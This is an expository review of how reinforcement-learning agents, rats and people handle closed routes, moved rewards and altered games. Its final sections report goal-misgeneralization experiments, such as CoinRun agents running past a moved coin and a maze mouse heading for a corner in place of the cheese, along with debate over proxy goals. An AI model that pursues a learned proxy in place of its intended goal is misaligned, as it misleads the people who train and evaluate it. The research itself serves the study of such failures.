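The successor agent recovers with practice. If each trip ends at the closed link and the learning rate is 0.05, the value of going to A falls from 0.9 to 0.855, then 0.812, then 0.772. Only the third drop takes it below 0.81, so the agent makes three wasted trips before it switches to B.

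An agent that looked one step ahead and read the row for A would detect the closed link and pass the test. It would fail if one more cell separated S from A, so a useful test puts the closed link several steps from the start.

### Simulated detours

Russek and colleagues ran such a test on a 10 by 10 grid, 500 times for each algorithm. The agent explored for 10,000 steps, then learned to fetch a reward in five trips from the start. They then walled off its route, put the agent in the cell just before the wall and let it try to move on 40 times. With a learned successor representation, the agent's values at the start still favoured the blocked route. No choice of learning rate or other setting made it pass the test, whereas a fully model-based agent took the new shortest path at once.

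They also tried two repairs, one of which was an agent that stored the one-step connections and recalculated M before each decision. It passed the detour test, but M still depended on the agent's old policy. When the researchers put a reward of 20 in a corner that its usual routes led away from, the agent kept collecting a reward of 10 elsewhere, even though it had already sampled the larger one. It did so because M, based on its past behaviour, predicted that it would almost never reach that corner. The researchers call this a policy revaluation test, and it is a good way to detect agents whose plans depend on their old habits.

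Between trips, the other agent replayed remembered moves to refresh M, much as Dyna-Q refreshes Q. After 10,000 replayed moves it handled the detour, the moved reward and the new corner. With too little replay it handled only the moved reward, and Dyna-Q with too little replay failed all three. So a subject that reroutes on its first trip may have planned the route then or may have replayed the change while resting. An experimenter has to limit the rest to tell these apart.

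Most animal experiments are less strict. Animals usually discover a barrier by walking to it from the start, as Tolman's rats did in 1930, and on the way they pass through every state whose row in the successor representation is out of date. Russek and colleagues note that a successor representation might therefore be enough to explain the animals' behavior. They consider the evidence that animals can use a closure they learned about in isolation surprisingly limited. The human evidence is somewhat better. Simon and Daw had people navigate a changing maze and found that a learned successor representation fitted their choices poorly compared with ordinary model-based learning.

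### People who relearn half of a route

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people directly on the difference in the table above. In their first experiment, 58 people watched chains of three pictures that each ended in a reward, and learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. Then they saw only the later part of each chain. In some games the rewards at the two ends had swapped, and in others the middle pictures now led to the opposite ends. Both changes made the other starting picture the better choice, but nobody had seen a starting picture since the change.

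A model-based learner should switch its preference equally after both changes, and a model-free learner should not switch after either. People switched more after the rewards swapped than after the connections swapped. But they switched more after the connections swapped than in control games where nothing changed, which a pure successor representation can't explain. They also took longer to answer after the connections swapped, as they would if they sometimes recalculated.

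People may learn new connections more slowly than new rewards, which would be a simpler explanation of the result. To address this, the second experiment had participants move an avatar through the rooms of a castle, and one game put a large new reward in a room that their learned route avoided. Only a reward had changed, yet people switched routes about as rarely as they did after connections changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people mix a successor representation with model-based planning.

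A larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), reproduced only part of this. It gave 520 people a longer version online, set in either a virtual flat or a virtual bar. Among the 130 light drinkers who played in the flat, changed connections produced no more switching than the control game. But these players adapted to a large reward in a neglected place as well as to any other change of reward. They also answered faster after a change of connections (about 529 milliseconds) than after a change of reward (576), whereas the 2017 participants answered more slowly after a change of connections.

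Musial and colleagues suggest that their participants built M from the first four trials, which sent everyone down each path once, and not from the route they later preferred. The researchers could not rule out a model-based learner that updates connections slowly, an explanation the castle experiment had seemed to rule out. In both studies, people found a changed connection harder to use than a changed reward. This is fairly good evidence that people store something less flexible than a full map, at least for newly learned chains of pictures and rooms, but it doesn't settle what they store.

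### Rats, people and agents in one maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, put rats, people and algorithms through the same detours. The maze was a square of 10 by 10 removable tiles with a hidden goal in a fixed place. Nine rats ran it on a real platform two metres wide for chocolate milk, and 18 people walked a virtual copy for money, with fog that hid all but the neighbouring tiles. Everyone first learned to reach the goal with all the tiles in place. Then the researchers removed tiles to leave gaps that blocked the direct way, and changed the layout 25 times. Each layout lasted ten trials of up to 45 seconds, with starting points that called for longer and more winding routes as the trials went on.

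The three agents started with ideal values for the open floor. The model-free agent tended to get stuck in one region when a gap cut off its learned route. The model-based agent kept a map of which tiles were present, corrected the map whenever the agent came next to a tile, and searched it for the shortest path. The successor agent at first made much the same mistakes as the model-free agent, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

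De Cothi and colleagues compared the agents with rats and people by making each agent follow the path a rat or person had taken and calculating how probable the agent's own values made each move. The successor agent best explained 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. The model-based agent came second and the model-free agent last. The researchers also let 100 agents of each kind choose their own routes on every layout, with settings fitted to each rat or person, and the successor agents' paths were closest to the real ones overall. People's paths were closer to the model-based agents' in the first five trials on a new layout and to the successor agents' in the last five.

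The model-based agent reached the goal more often than the other two agents, and in the first five trials on a layout it also did better than the people. So the algorithm that solves a detour best is not necessarily the one that best describes a subject, and a score alone is poor evidence of how the subject solved the detour.

The comparison is limited because it included only three candidates, none of which replayed old moves or followed the edge of a gap, as Lumelsky and Stepanov's robot would. A rat that heads for the goal, reaches a gap and follows its edge might look more like the successor agent than the other two without storing anything like M. The rats and people also found each gap during their own trips, so the results are better evidence of how quickly they learned a new layout than of whether they could use a closure they had learned of elsewhere.

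### Local changes and deep networks

All these mazes are small enough for a table to hold every state. Whether a large neural network that learns a model also adapts like a model-based agent is a separate question, which *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen et al., 2020) tests by adapting the neuroscientists' design. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

An agent first learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The reward of 4 then drops to 1, and for a while every episode starts inside a zone around that end point which the agent can't leave. It learns about the lower reward but gets no practice at going anywhere else. Finally, episodes start from all over the task. An agent that plans with an accurate model should now go to the end point worth 2 from nearly everywhere, and the regret is how far the agent falls short of this. Changing one reward changes the best route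 from most starting points, much as in the policy revaluation test.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model, adapted poorly in a version of the Mountain Car task. Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, improved the test and found that two other systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. These systems had learned their original tasks from relatively little experience, so an agent that learns a task quickly may still fail to replan when part of it changes. Wan and colleagues also modified a version of Dyna that uses a linear model, and the modified version adapted well.

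The earlier failures came at least partly from how the agents handled old data. Deep agents usually train on a large store of past experience, which discards the oldest items first. While the store still holds experience of the old reward, the model learns a mixture of old and new. If the agent discards all its old experience, the network forgets the rest of the task. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues reported that deleting only the old experience close to new observations let a deep version of Dyna, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all adapt effectively to local changes in reward. The earlier failures therefore don't show that deep networks are unable to adapt to such changes.

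### Remembered paths and uncertain maps

Madani and colleagues liken their agent that repeated the previous day's route to a model-free policy, because it stores an action for each place but not which other places can be reached from there. The agent did much worse than their map-based planner when the barriers changed daily and some moves did not go as intended.

The planning agent has to allow for its map being out of date. It records whether each neighbouring cell was empty, a barrier or food, and on which day. From experience, it learns how likely a record of a given age is to still be correct. If a tenth of the barriers move each night, a barrier recorded yesterday should still be there about nine times in ten. Before setting out, the agent samples a possible set of barriers from these probabilities and searches for a path to where the food is likely to be. If the path fails, it samples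 again and replans.

Remembering more days helps when the target moves in a pattern. When the food alternated between two corners, the agent needed 178 steps on average with one day of notes and 28 with two, because the note from two days ago gave the right corner. Unreliable movement worsens the agent's performance, because it tracks its position by adding up its own moves. With enough noise, a simple agent that steps towards the smell of food and otherwise wanders at random does better than this planning agent.

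The researchers also tested DQN, a neural network that learns values by trial and error. On an empty, unchanging 15-by-15 grid, it averaged 80 steps to the food over 20 days, compared with 14 for the shortest route, and it needed about 200 days to average 20. With a tenth of the cells blocked, its learning became unstable, and on some grids it took tens of thousands of steps to reach the food even after several days. A method that has to learn each new layout by updating its weights will have difficulty when the barriers move every night.

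### Relearning and rerouting with fixed weights

After the maze changes, every agent in this section adapts by updating something it has stored, whether Q, M, a map or the weights of a network. In most later tests of trained networks, the experimenter fixes the weights after training and then adds a wall or moves the target. Because the weights can no longer change, a network that goes round the wall must do so through what it computes from its current observations or from its memory of the episode.

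The two kinds of test can easily give different results. An agent that fails on its first encounter with a wall may find the way round after a hundred more training episodes, as the successor agent does after a few wasted trips. This measures how fast the agent learns but gives very little evidence of whether it could replan. A network with fixed weights may reroute at once in any maze that resembles its training mazes but never improve in one that doesn't.

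Performance also depends on the network's input. If the input shows the whole maze from above, it includes a new wall from the first step. The network's information is then as current as a model-based agent's corrected map, and it can fail only by using that information poorly. A network whose input covers only nearby cells has no information about the wall until it gets close.

An agent's memory can change even when its weights are fixed. When Madani and colleagues stopped their planning agent from updating its notes after day 10, its performance declined as the barriers kept moving, although its planning method stayed the same. A test of a network with memory therefore has to specify whether the memory carries over between episodes.

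If an agent may have learned the wrong target, its weights should stay fixed during the test. If it keeps learning from the intended reward, the reward can correct its target while the experimenter is trying to measure it, and the agent might have learned a detour to the right place only during the test.

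## Deep reinforcement learning agents in altered mazes and games, 2016–2025

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network with many layers to choose actions based on raw input, such as the pixels of a game screen. From about 2016, researchers used it to train agents to find their way through 3D mazes, and several groups then tested agents with fixed weights in altered mazes or games. Results from before 2025 are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

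### Unfamiliar mazes and houses

An agent that can't use what it learns about a new place is unlikely to choose a good detour when a route there is closed. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested this ability with 1,100 random mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. They trained an agent on up to 1,000 of the mazes and kept 100 for testing. The agent received the view in front of it, its last action and its last reward. Each time it reached the goal, it got 10 points and reappeared in the same maze with the goal in the same place. It had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as possible. They trained it with A3C, an algorithm published in 2016 that improves a policy and an estimate of long-run value together.

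An agent that remembers the way should need less time for later visits than for the first. If it reaches the goal N times, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, the researchers calculate

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N-\tau_1},$$

which is the time to the first arrival divided by the average time between later ones. An agent that arrives at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 scores 3, while one that searches afresh every time scores about 1.

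In a single maze with a fixed goal, the trained agent took close to the shortest path. When the maze stayed the same but the goal changed between episodes, it generally returned to a goal faster than it had first found it, though not by the shortest route. After training on 1,000 mazes, it took about as long to return to a goal as to find it the first time. This happened in ten of the training mazes as well as in 100 unseen ones, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the result. The agent had learned to explore mazes but not to remember its way around a particular one.

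Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent in two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. The agent took the shorter route 50.4 per cent of the time in one maze and 42.6 per cent in the other, which is about chance. They did not block or open any routes, but an agent that picks at random between two open routes will get round a closed one only by exploring.

A blind agent did much better in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), after training for about 2 billion steps in 483 virtual copies of real buildings. It had no camera or touch sensor, but it always knew its position and heading relative to its starting point, and where the target was. It reached the target on 95.1 per cent of 1,008 trips in 18 houses it had never entered. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents in a single house with fixed coordinates.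 These agents learned the shortest paths there but never reached the target in a new house. Dhiman and colleagues' agent had to work out its position from images, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

The wall-following robot that Lumelsky and Stepanov described in 1987 can reach a target in an unfamiliar house, so an agent's success at this isn't evidence of planning. Wijmans and colleagues built a version of that robot and told it which way to turn at each wall, and it reached the target on every trip. They also scored route efficiency from 0 to 100, counting each successful trip as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, and each failure as zero. The robot scored 46, the blind agent 62.9 and an agent with a depth camera 83.0. The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, but it evidently did more than follow them. When the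 researchers cut its memory to a single step, it almost never reached the target. Its performance improved as they lengthened the memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

### Shortcuts through a house that stayed the same

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues had one agent walk from the start to the target, then gave its final memory to a second agent that made the same trip. The second agent scored 85.0 for route length, 13 points more than second agents did when they began with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. The 13 points are a fairer measure of the memory's value than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents, because the researchers left out the trips that the first agent failed to complete. The memory was equally useful for the trip back.

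The second agents saved distance mostly by leaving out loops. Of 216 trips by the first agent, 62 per cent contained at least one loop, and the loops averaged about 8 metres. The second agents also crossed ground the first had not covered. They might, for example, cross a room diagonally where the first agent had gone along two sides. On trips where the first agent's route was less efficient than usual, the second agents strayed from its path by an average of 0.32 metres on the way to the target and 0.55 metres on the way back.

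No doors opened or closed in these houses, so the experiment shows that the memory contains usable information about the layout, but not that the agent could replan if the layout changed. Skipping a loop may also be simpler than comparing routes. The agent's past positions were harder to recover from its memory when they lay on a loop, so the second agent may have skipped the loops because the memory held little information about them.

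### Doors that open and close

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, changed the available routes during an episode. Their work drew on research into grid cells, neurons that fire at many evenly spaced locations as an animal moves. One theory is that animals use these cells to work out the direct line to a place they remember.

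The researchers first trained a network to track its position from its own speed and turns, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. They then built this network into an agent that saw the maze from a first-person view. When the agent reached a goal, it stored that layer's activity. At every later step, the part of the agent that chose its moves received both the stored pattern and the current one.

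The researchers compared this agent with one that received signals like those of place cells, and with a plain A3C agent. Every episode had a new maze and lasted 90 seconds. Each arrival earned 10 points and sent the agent to a random place in the maze. In one task the maze stayed the same throughout the episode. In the other, doors opened and closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so a route that had just worked could now be shut. Banino and colleagues report these average scores:

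| Maze | Change during the episode | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | A3C agent | Professional player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | None | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Rooms with doors | Doors open and close at random after each arrival | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Five parallel corridors | Four more doors open after the first arrival | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | Not tested |

The grid-cell agent scored 18 per cent lower in the rooms with doors than in the rooms without them. The other two agents scored about 65 per cent lower, and the professional player scored 8 per cent lower after only ten practice episodes in each maze. These results are the best evidence of rerouting in these navigation studies, but the agents had trained with changing doors, so a closed door was not a new kind of obstacle for them.

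The five corridors were a version of the 1946 sunburst maze. At first the agent had to reach the goal through the only open door. All five doors then opened, and the agent went back to the start. The grid-cell agent mostly used the doors that led most directly to the goal. The 1946 experimenters had closed the path the rats knew, but Banino and colleagues left the old door open, so an agent that ignored the new doors could still reach the goal, only more slowly.

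The researchers also built a maze with three corridors on each side and kept the shortest corridor closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent had seen inside it. The grid-cell and place-cell agents did about equally well during training. But when the researchers opened every corridor, the grid-cell agent took the short one, while the other agents kept to the longer routes they had learned.

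An agent that knows the direction of the goal can take a newly opened door without comparing routes, by heading toward the goal through whatever opening lies nearest the straight line to it. Consistent with this, the grid-cell agent's value estimates in a larger maze roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal. Banino and colleagues think the agent combined this kind of steering with some way of avoiding barriers. A stricter test would open a door that lies in the direction of the goal but leads to a dead end.

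### A hidden goal without a map

Finding a hidden goal from a new starting point is also weaker evidence of a map than it seems. In the water maze, a standard rodent test, the animal swims around a pool until it finds a platform under the surface. Researchers have often assumed that an animal needs a map to solve such a task in an open space.

In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2025) gave a similar task to small networks with no memory. The arena was a square with four distinguishable walls and a circular patch that the agent couldn't see. In the simplest version, the network's only input was which wall lay along each of a few lines of sight, and its output set the agent's turning and speed. The researchers trained it with evolution strategies rather than reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies try many slightly different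 networks and move towards the better ones.

The networks learned to reach the patch reliably from random starting points. Some moved in straight segments and turned sharply when two corners of the arena appeared at particular angles. Others looped repeatedly while drifting towards the patch. When the input also included distances to the walls, the agents went almost straight to the patch. Noise in the angles disrupted the agents that moved in straight segments but not the ones that looped.

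The patch never moved and no routes were blocked. The agent's input contained only the walls, so the agent would keep going to the old place if the patch moved. Banino and colleagues also used a square arena with an unmarked goal, but they moved the goal between episodes. An agent had to find it, remember where it was and return from other starting points, which a fixed rule linking views to turns can't do.

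### Barrier problems for children and programs

Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which researchers can rebuild experiments from animal psychology. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a square space, 40 times as wide as the agent, that experimenters can fill with food, walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes. A 2020 competition tested agents on 900 tasks that their developers hadn't seen.

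*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) describes the ten levels of the tasks. In one level, food is partly hidden behind fixed obstacles that the agent has to go around. In another, the agent finds no food in one part of the arena and has to infer that there is some elsewhere. This is close to the detours in which an animal loses sight of its goal.

Researchers also gave 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to 59 children. According to *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the children did significantly better than the competition's agents on all but the easiest levels. On one task, 42 per cent of the children succeeded, including 60 per cent of the ten-year-olds, while none of the agents did. The children had prepared with only a two-minute video and some tutorial levels, but they had years of experience with solid objects, whereas the agents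 had encountered only a few kinds of object in a small virtual world.

This comparison is weak evidence about detours in particular. Only four of the 40 tasks come from the level on fixed obstacles, and a child who does better on them may be better at realising there is food behind the wall, at steering, or at choosing a way round. The 2024 comparison of language models with the children and the ten best competition agents used the same 40 tasks, so it has the same limitation.

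### Breakout with a shifted paddle and an added wall

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a set of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C agents on a standard version and then changed the layout. In one variant, the paddle sat a few pixels higher. In another, the player had to aim the ball around a wall in the middle of the screen, so the ball had to take a detour but the agent did not.

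The researchers compared A3C with their own method, which learns rules for how objects move and what earns a reward. It searches a short way into the future for actions that lead to a reward, carries them out and searches again. Because this method's input was a list of objects and their properties, the researchers also tested A3C agents whose input included similar information about objects. Average scores per episode were:

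| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks reappear in a new place after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |

The method that planned coped with the new paddle position and the wall without further training. The A3C scores are harder to interpret because Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score on the standard game, so readers can't calculate how much the agents lost. The scores also varied widely from episode to episode, and each A3C figure is an average of the two best training attempts out of five.

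The researchers also trained a different kind of network, which reuses what it has learned on one task for the next, and continued its training on the version with the wall. It relearned the game through considerable further training and did not show that it could adapt at once.

### Simplified Atari games

A drop in score is hard to interpret when the altered game may be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem by making Atari games easier, or at least no harder. They edited the games' memory to stop cars, remove enemies, recolour objects or change a maze. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and they tested it on the original and on one or more variants without further training.

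The table shows scores before and after the change for three algorithms. DQN learns the value of each action, PPO adjusts the policy in small steps, and IMPALA, which used a more complex network here, collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The last column shows whether human players' scores rose or fell.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | Fell |
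| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | Rose |
| Amidar: player's figure becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | Rose |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | Rose |
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | Rose |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | Rose |
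| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | Rose |

Ms. Pac-Man is the only game in the table with a new maze layout, which closes some familiar routes and opens others. All three algorithms lost more than four-fifths of their score. Human players' scores also fell, but by less. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe path that didn't work in the new maze.

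In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid to colour them in while being chased by enemies. The paint roller variant changes only how the player's figure looks, yet all three algorithms lost most of their score. In a second variant, which turned the enemies into pigs, PPO scored 1,313, better than on the original game, while DQN fell to 480. A newer relative of DQN called i-DQN showed the opposite pattern to PPO, keeping most of its score with the paint roller (666 before, 529 after) but falling to 70 with the pigs. So agents that play the same game about equally well can depend on very different details of the picture.

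About 130 people took part in the comparison, at least eight for each of 15 games. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played a variant for another 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants. To compare players with very different scores, the researchers calculated the relative change

$$\frac{(M'-R')-(M-R)}{|M-R|},$$

where M and M′ are a player's scores on the original and the variant, and R and R′ are the scores of an agent that acts at random. A value of −1 means that the player now does no better than chance. By this measure even IMPALA, which held up best of the networks trained on pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

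The comparison favours people because they played the variant last, after about 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The human scores are still good evidence that most variants aren't harder than the originals, and fast learning is unlikely to be the only reason people coped with a red paddle.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels did better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one kind, which turns the list into a decision tree, lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay still caused large drops. A3C also still did poorly with information about objects when Kansky and colleagues added a wall to Breakout. Failure to recognise objects therefore explains only part of the poor results.

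### Targets that move during an episode

In the mazes of Dhiman and colleagues and of Banino and colleagues, the goal stayed in one place until the episode ended. The closest case to a target that moves while an agent is pursuing it is the version of Breakout in the last row of that game's table. Its only bricks formed a single group, which vanished when the ball hit any of them and reappeared at a random position, so the player then had to aim at the new position.

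Schema Networks scored 21.4 on this version, against 36.3 on the standard game, and A3C scored about 7. Schema Networks could follow the target because it read the bricks' position again each time it planned. But the bricks moved only after a hit and never while the ball was approaching, so an agent that made a fixed plan after each hit could also pass this test. Part of the drop may also come from having only one small target.

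After their agent had found the unmarked goal in the square arena, Banino and colleagues replaced its stored goal pattern with the pattern for another place. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although nothing was there, as rats in a water maze circle the spot where the platform used to be. This shows that the stored pattern determined where the agent went. But the arena had no obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have found a way round a wall to reach a false goal.

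### Lost skills and missing goals

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and they call such policies misaligned. That description covers two different failures. One occurs in Pong, where the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents used its position to judge where the ball was. When the opponent stands still, the agent loses this information. It may still be trying to return the ball, so this looks like a capability failure.

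In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her baby and also earns points by punching the monkeys that attack her. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents put punching enemies ahead of rescuing the baby. In the variant without enemies, the score fell from 13,525 to 0. This could happen if an agent had learned to pursue monkeys and had none left to pursue, even if it could still climb, or if the absence of enemies confused it. The drop in score doesn't distinguish these explanations, and neither do the human scores, which only show that the baby was within reach.

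Recording what an agent aims for is more informative than recording only its score. Kansky and colleagues did this in a version of Breakout where six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one. The colours were mixed at random during training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. Schema Networks aimed for the good side, whereas A3C showed no preference and averaged close to zero. A score near zero could also have come from missing the ball, but an agent that hits both sides equally can still play and lacks the intended goal. The coin agents described earlier are a clearer case, because they ran competently to the end of the level while missing the coin.

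A similar test could settle the Kangaroo case. An experimenter could put a single harmless monkey on a platform well away from the baby and watch where the agent climbs. If the agent goes to the monkey, it has kept its skills and pursues the wrong target. If it wanders or stands still, the experimenter would have to restore the other enemies one at a time to find out whether it had lost its skills or only the cues it relied on.

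## Agents that pursue the wrong target in unseen levels, 2021–2025

The Kangaroo scores are ambiguous because nobody placed a decoy that would show what the agents were pursuing. Langosco and colleagues placed decoys in four games adapted from Procgen, a benchmark with procedurally generated levels. In each game, the reward coincided with something else during training, and the researchers separated the two in levels the agents had never seen. They trained the agents with PPO, normally on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single image, so it couldn't count its moves or remember where it had been.

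### Coins placed at random

The agents described earlier, which kept heading for the right-hand end after the researchers moved the coin, were playing CoinRun. In this game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else changes the score. The coin was next to the end wall in training and at a random place the agent could reach in the test levels.

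On levels like the training ones, the researchers counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure. On levels with the coin moved, they separately counted how often it reached the end without getting the coin. Slides by Langosco and colleagues show that changing the contrast of the picture can also cause a capability failure in the same game.

They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. When 2 per cent of the levels were changed, or about 2,000 in 100,000, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares helped further. Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the 2021 version of the work, said the rate fell by a factor of three. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose, and suggested that they might have learned that going right wasn't enough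 but weren't yet good at anything more complicated.

Even the agents trained with every coin at the end touched the moved coin slightly more often than the researchers estimated they would if they couldn't see it, so the coin may have weakly attracted them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests they touched it only by chance.

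Shah and colleagues also spread the training coins over the last 20 per cent of the level. These agents went for the coin wherever it lay in the test levels, so the training levels didn't have to cover every position. According to the web page *coinrun videos*, which shows randomly selected episodes of these agents, the original agent passes the coin and reaches the end of the level, having dodged the monsters and obstacles, but earns nothing before the time runs out.

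### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a maze game as a mouse, with a piece of cheese as the reward. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese's location. One possible reason is that heading for the corner and picking up any cheese nearby still earned nearly all the reward.

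In another version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so no position could serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of cases (n = 102), far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In a June 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe a version in which an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In both tests, the agents preferred the familiar colour to the familiar shape.

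The preference for colour may be an accident of a particular training run. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events of a training run. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the effect in a simpler environment and found that changing only the seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The preference depended on which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent had learned to use to detect the object. About one agent in 500 solved the task in an unusual way. Before blocking the path to a proxy, an experimenter therefore has to find out which proxy the particular agent has learned.

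Keys and Chests is a maze in which the agent needs a key to open a chest and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was nearly always right. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Even in training, the reward gave the agent little reason to skip extra keys. With a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps later lowers its value by only about 5 per cent, so the agent lost very little by making detours for keys. Shimi proposed reading the behaviour as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which is an inefficient order but includes the intended goal.

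The top right corner of the picture shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests were still closed, much like James's iron filings pressed against the card. Among these four games, this is the closest case to a target with every route blocked, and the agent neither gave up nor turned to something it could reach.

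### A wall the agent could walk through

In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that moved right also reached the end wall and the coin. Tests with the coin elsewhere ruled out the coin as the main target, but didn't show whether the agent was seeking the wall or just moving right. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after overshooting.

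PPO trains a network with two outputs: the actor, which chooses the agent's moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward to guide training. On 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor then moved the agent on from there.

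Anyone inferring the agent's target from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall. Koch and colleagues had already found a similar mismatch in 2021. Jacob Hilton and co-workers had published a study of a CoinRun agent's network in which the critic appeared to value the coin. When Koch and colleagues ran the same agent in levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin and went to the end, and the coin generally stopped adding to the critic's estimate. Hilton pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on an older version of the game, so the altered levels were more unfamiliar to it than Koch and colleagues had realised.

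Of these experiments, the passable wall comes closest to perturbing the proxy itself, but it removes an obstacle, whereas a detour test adds one. An agent following the rule "move right, and jump if something is in the way" would also have gone through the wall every time.

### Whether "move right" is a goal

In their 2021 post, Koch and colleagues called the proxies in CoinRun and the corner maze "action space proxies", meaning that the agent had replaced the reward with something simple to state in terms of its own moves, such as going as far right as possible. That sounds like a habit, but they also called the same thing the agent's behavioural objective, a goal in the sense of the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims without claiming anything about what is inside the agent.

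Most of the comments favoured describing the agents in terms of goals. Hilton wrote that the CoinRun agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". Rohin Shah, summarising the work for a newsletter, thought CoinRun was a particularly clear example because "the capabilities are robust but the objective is not". Shimi accepted the results but objected to treating the two games alike, since going to the top right corner of a maze "feels significantly more complex than always move right". Shimi also joked that the researchers' wish for a more rigorous definition of an objective showed the value of working out what goal-directedness means.

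The disagreement in this exchange was over how much a phrase like "move right" explains, since nobody argued outright that the CoinRun agent had only a habit. In CoinRun the phrase explains nearly all of the agent's behavior. Shah's summary describes the agent running to the far end and then jumping, which a rule of moving right and jumping at obstacles would also produce. The passable wall counts somewhat against Hilton's description, because the agent didn't stop where the level had always ended, but it doesn't refute the description, since the end of the level might mean the farthest point the agent can reach.

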